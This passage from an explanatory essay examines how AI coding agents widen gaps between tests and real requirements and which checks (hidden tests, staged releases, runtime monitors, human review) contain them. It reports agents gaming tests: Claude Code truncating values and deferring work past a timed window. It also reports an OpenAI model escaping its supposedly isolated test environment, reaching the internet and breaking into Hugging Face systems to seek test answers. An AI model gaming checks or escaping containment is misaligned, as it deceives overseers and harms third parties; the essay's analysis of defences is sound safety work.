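Demirer and colleagues attribute the difference between commits and releases mainly to the work that people still do, such as reviewing changes and preparing releases. Much of the extra code may therefore be correct but waiting for someone to review or release it, so the difference doesn't measure the share of faulty code. A release also doesn't show that a program works. In four app marketplaces, the number of new apps generally rose, but total use of new apps in their first three months did not. The new apps may be worse, or people may need more time to find them.

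The Remote Labor Index comes closer to measuring whether a customer would be satisfied. The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* describes it as a set of 240 freelance projects worth $144,000. People compare each result with a paid professional's work and count it as a success if it is at least as good. The best agent succeeded on 2.5% of the projects when the index appeared in 2025. In July 2026, the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reported 15.8% for Claude Fable 5. By November, Claude Fable 5.2 had reached 41.3%, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*.

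The evaluators see the whole result, so they can notice faults that nobody thought to write a test for. But they aren't the customers and don't use the results afterwards. Work that is usable but slightly worse than the professional's counts as a failure. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, also point out that the projects are well defined and fairly self-contained, so much of the requirement gap is closed before the agent starts. Even a very high score wouldn't show that an agent could handle a client who doesn't yet know what they want.

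### Do agents make the gaps larger?

Human programmers leave the same gaps. *One question I'd ask every team building agents* (Lorica, 2026) gives the example of a medical device for patients, which needs testing by patients and not only by trained nurses. Krentsel and colleagues trace the two gaps back through decades of work in engineering and economics. They argue that agents make the gaps more dangerous, because agents search faster, know less about the organisation and sometimes invent requirements or software packages that don't exist. Automatic deployment then spreads the resulting errors before anyone notices.

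The argument about search is the most convincing. If one design in 1,000 exploits a gap in the tests, a programmer who tries three designs has a 0.3% chance of finding such a design, while an agent that tries 1,000 has a 63% chance. If that design is also the fastest, a process that keeps the fastest one will select it.

Agents can also find gaps that people are unlikely to look for. In July 2026, an OpenAI model was taking a cybersecurity test in an environment that its developers believed was isolated. It exploited an unknown flaw, reached the internet and broke into production systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to look for the test's solutions.

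The experiments with key-value stores fit the argument. When Liu and colleagues ran Claude Code without Jitskit's planner, critic and auditor, it took shortcuts in several set-ups. In one, it truncated values to a fixed length, and in another it postponed part of the work until after the timed period. But nobody gave human programmers the same task and the same reward for speed, so it isn't clear how much worse the agents were. Agents can also narrow the gaps by auditing the work, as Jitskit's auditor did, or by asking the user about unclear requirements before they start. The evidence of danger is therefore strongest for agents that optimise a measured target, such as speed, against a fixed set of tests. For everyday changes, the company data show no sudden loss of quality, though many kinds of damage would not appear in those data.

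### Checks before and after release

Developers can withhold some checks from the agents that write the program. In Sion and April's proposal, a separate verifier writes tests from the specification before it sees any code. If the program fails, the agents that wrote it get an example of the failure but not the test. Each example reveals something about the hidden tests, so after many repairs the program may fit them too closely. A final set of checks that wasn't used during development avoids this problem.

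A staged release exposes a program to real conditions step by step. Krentsel and colleagues describe four stages:

1. The program runs on recorded or simulated requests.
2. It receives a copy of the real requests, but users get their answers from the old version.
3. It serves a small group of users.
4. Developers extend it to everyone in steps, and stop if automatic checks report a problem.

The second stage would have exposed the faulty store as soon as someone compared its answers with the old version's. Rare faults take longer to appear. If a fault affects one request in 10,000, a trial with 1,000 requests has about a 10% chance of triggering it, while a trial with 30,000 has a 95% chance. A fault that occurs only at the end of the year won't appear in a June trial of any size.

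After release, a runtime monitor can keep checking a requirement or an assumption. For the store, it could record a short fingerprint of every value written and compare it with the value returned later. For refunds, it could compare the agents' reports with the payment provider's ledger and raise an alarm if the provider takes longer than two seconds. Developers have to decide in advance what an alarm triggers, such as halting the release. If agents derive the monitors from the same incomplete requirements as the program, the monitors may miss the same things, so Krentsel and colleagues also recommend independent measurements.

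Rolling back to the previous version stops further damage but doesn't always undo what has already happened. Restoring the old store doesn't recover addresses that the new one never saved, and the shop can't simply recall money sent to the wrong account. Krentsel and colleagues therefore want a person to approve irreversible actions, while agents can carry out reversible ones alone. They also recommend strict limits on what agents can reach. Blocking internet access and withholding usable passwords would have contained the break-in at Hugging Face, whatever the model tried.

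The reliability of human approval depends on how carefully the reviewer checks the work. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* examined pull requests from 224 organisations.

In this 2026 analysis, someone other than the author reviewed about 80% of the pull requests without traces of AI. The share was typically about eight percentage points lower for those with such traces. By June 2026, reviewers' comments per line of code had fallen to 36% of their early 2024 level for pull requests with AI and to 46% for the others. On GitHub more widely, Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026), in *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, found that most AI-generated pull requests got no review, and that AI agents dominated the reviews that took place.

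Developers report a mixture of human and automatic review. In the survey *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), 79% of respondents used AI to understand pull requests or guide their review. Between 39% and 46% had it draft comments that a person then checked, and 13% to 23% let it comment on its own. Only 14% used agents to assign work to other reviewing agents. 89% said they check whether an AI reviewer's comments are valid. The survey results concern code review and don't show how many teams use monitors, staged releases or rollback.

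Reserving human approval for unusual or costly decisions would save people's attention. But Krentsel and colleagues, drawing on older research on automation, point out that people who see only the rare, difficult cases get little practice with ordinary ones, and so may be less able to tell when an agent's request is unusual.
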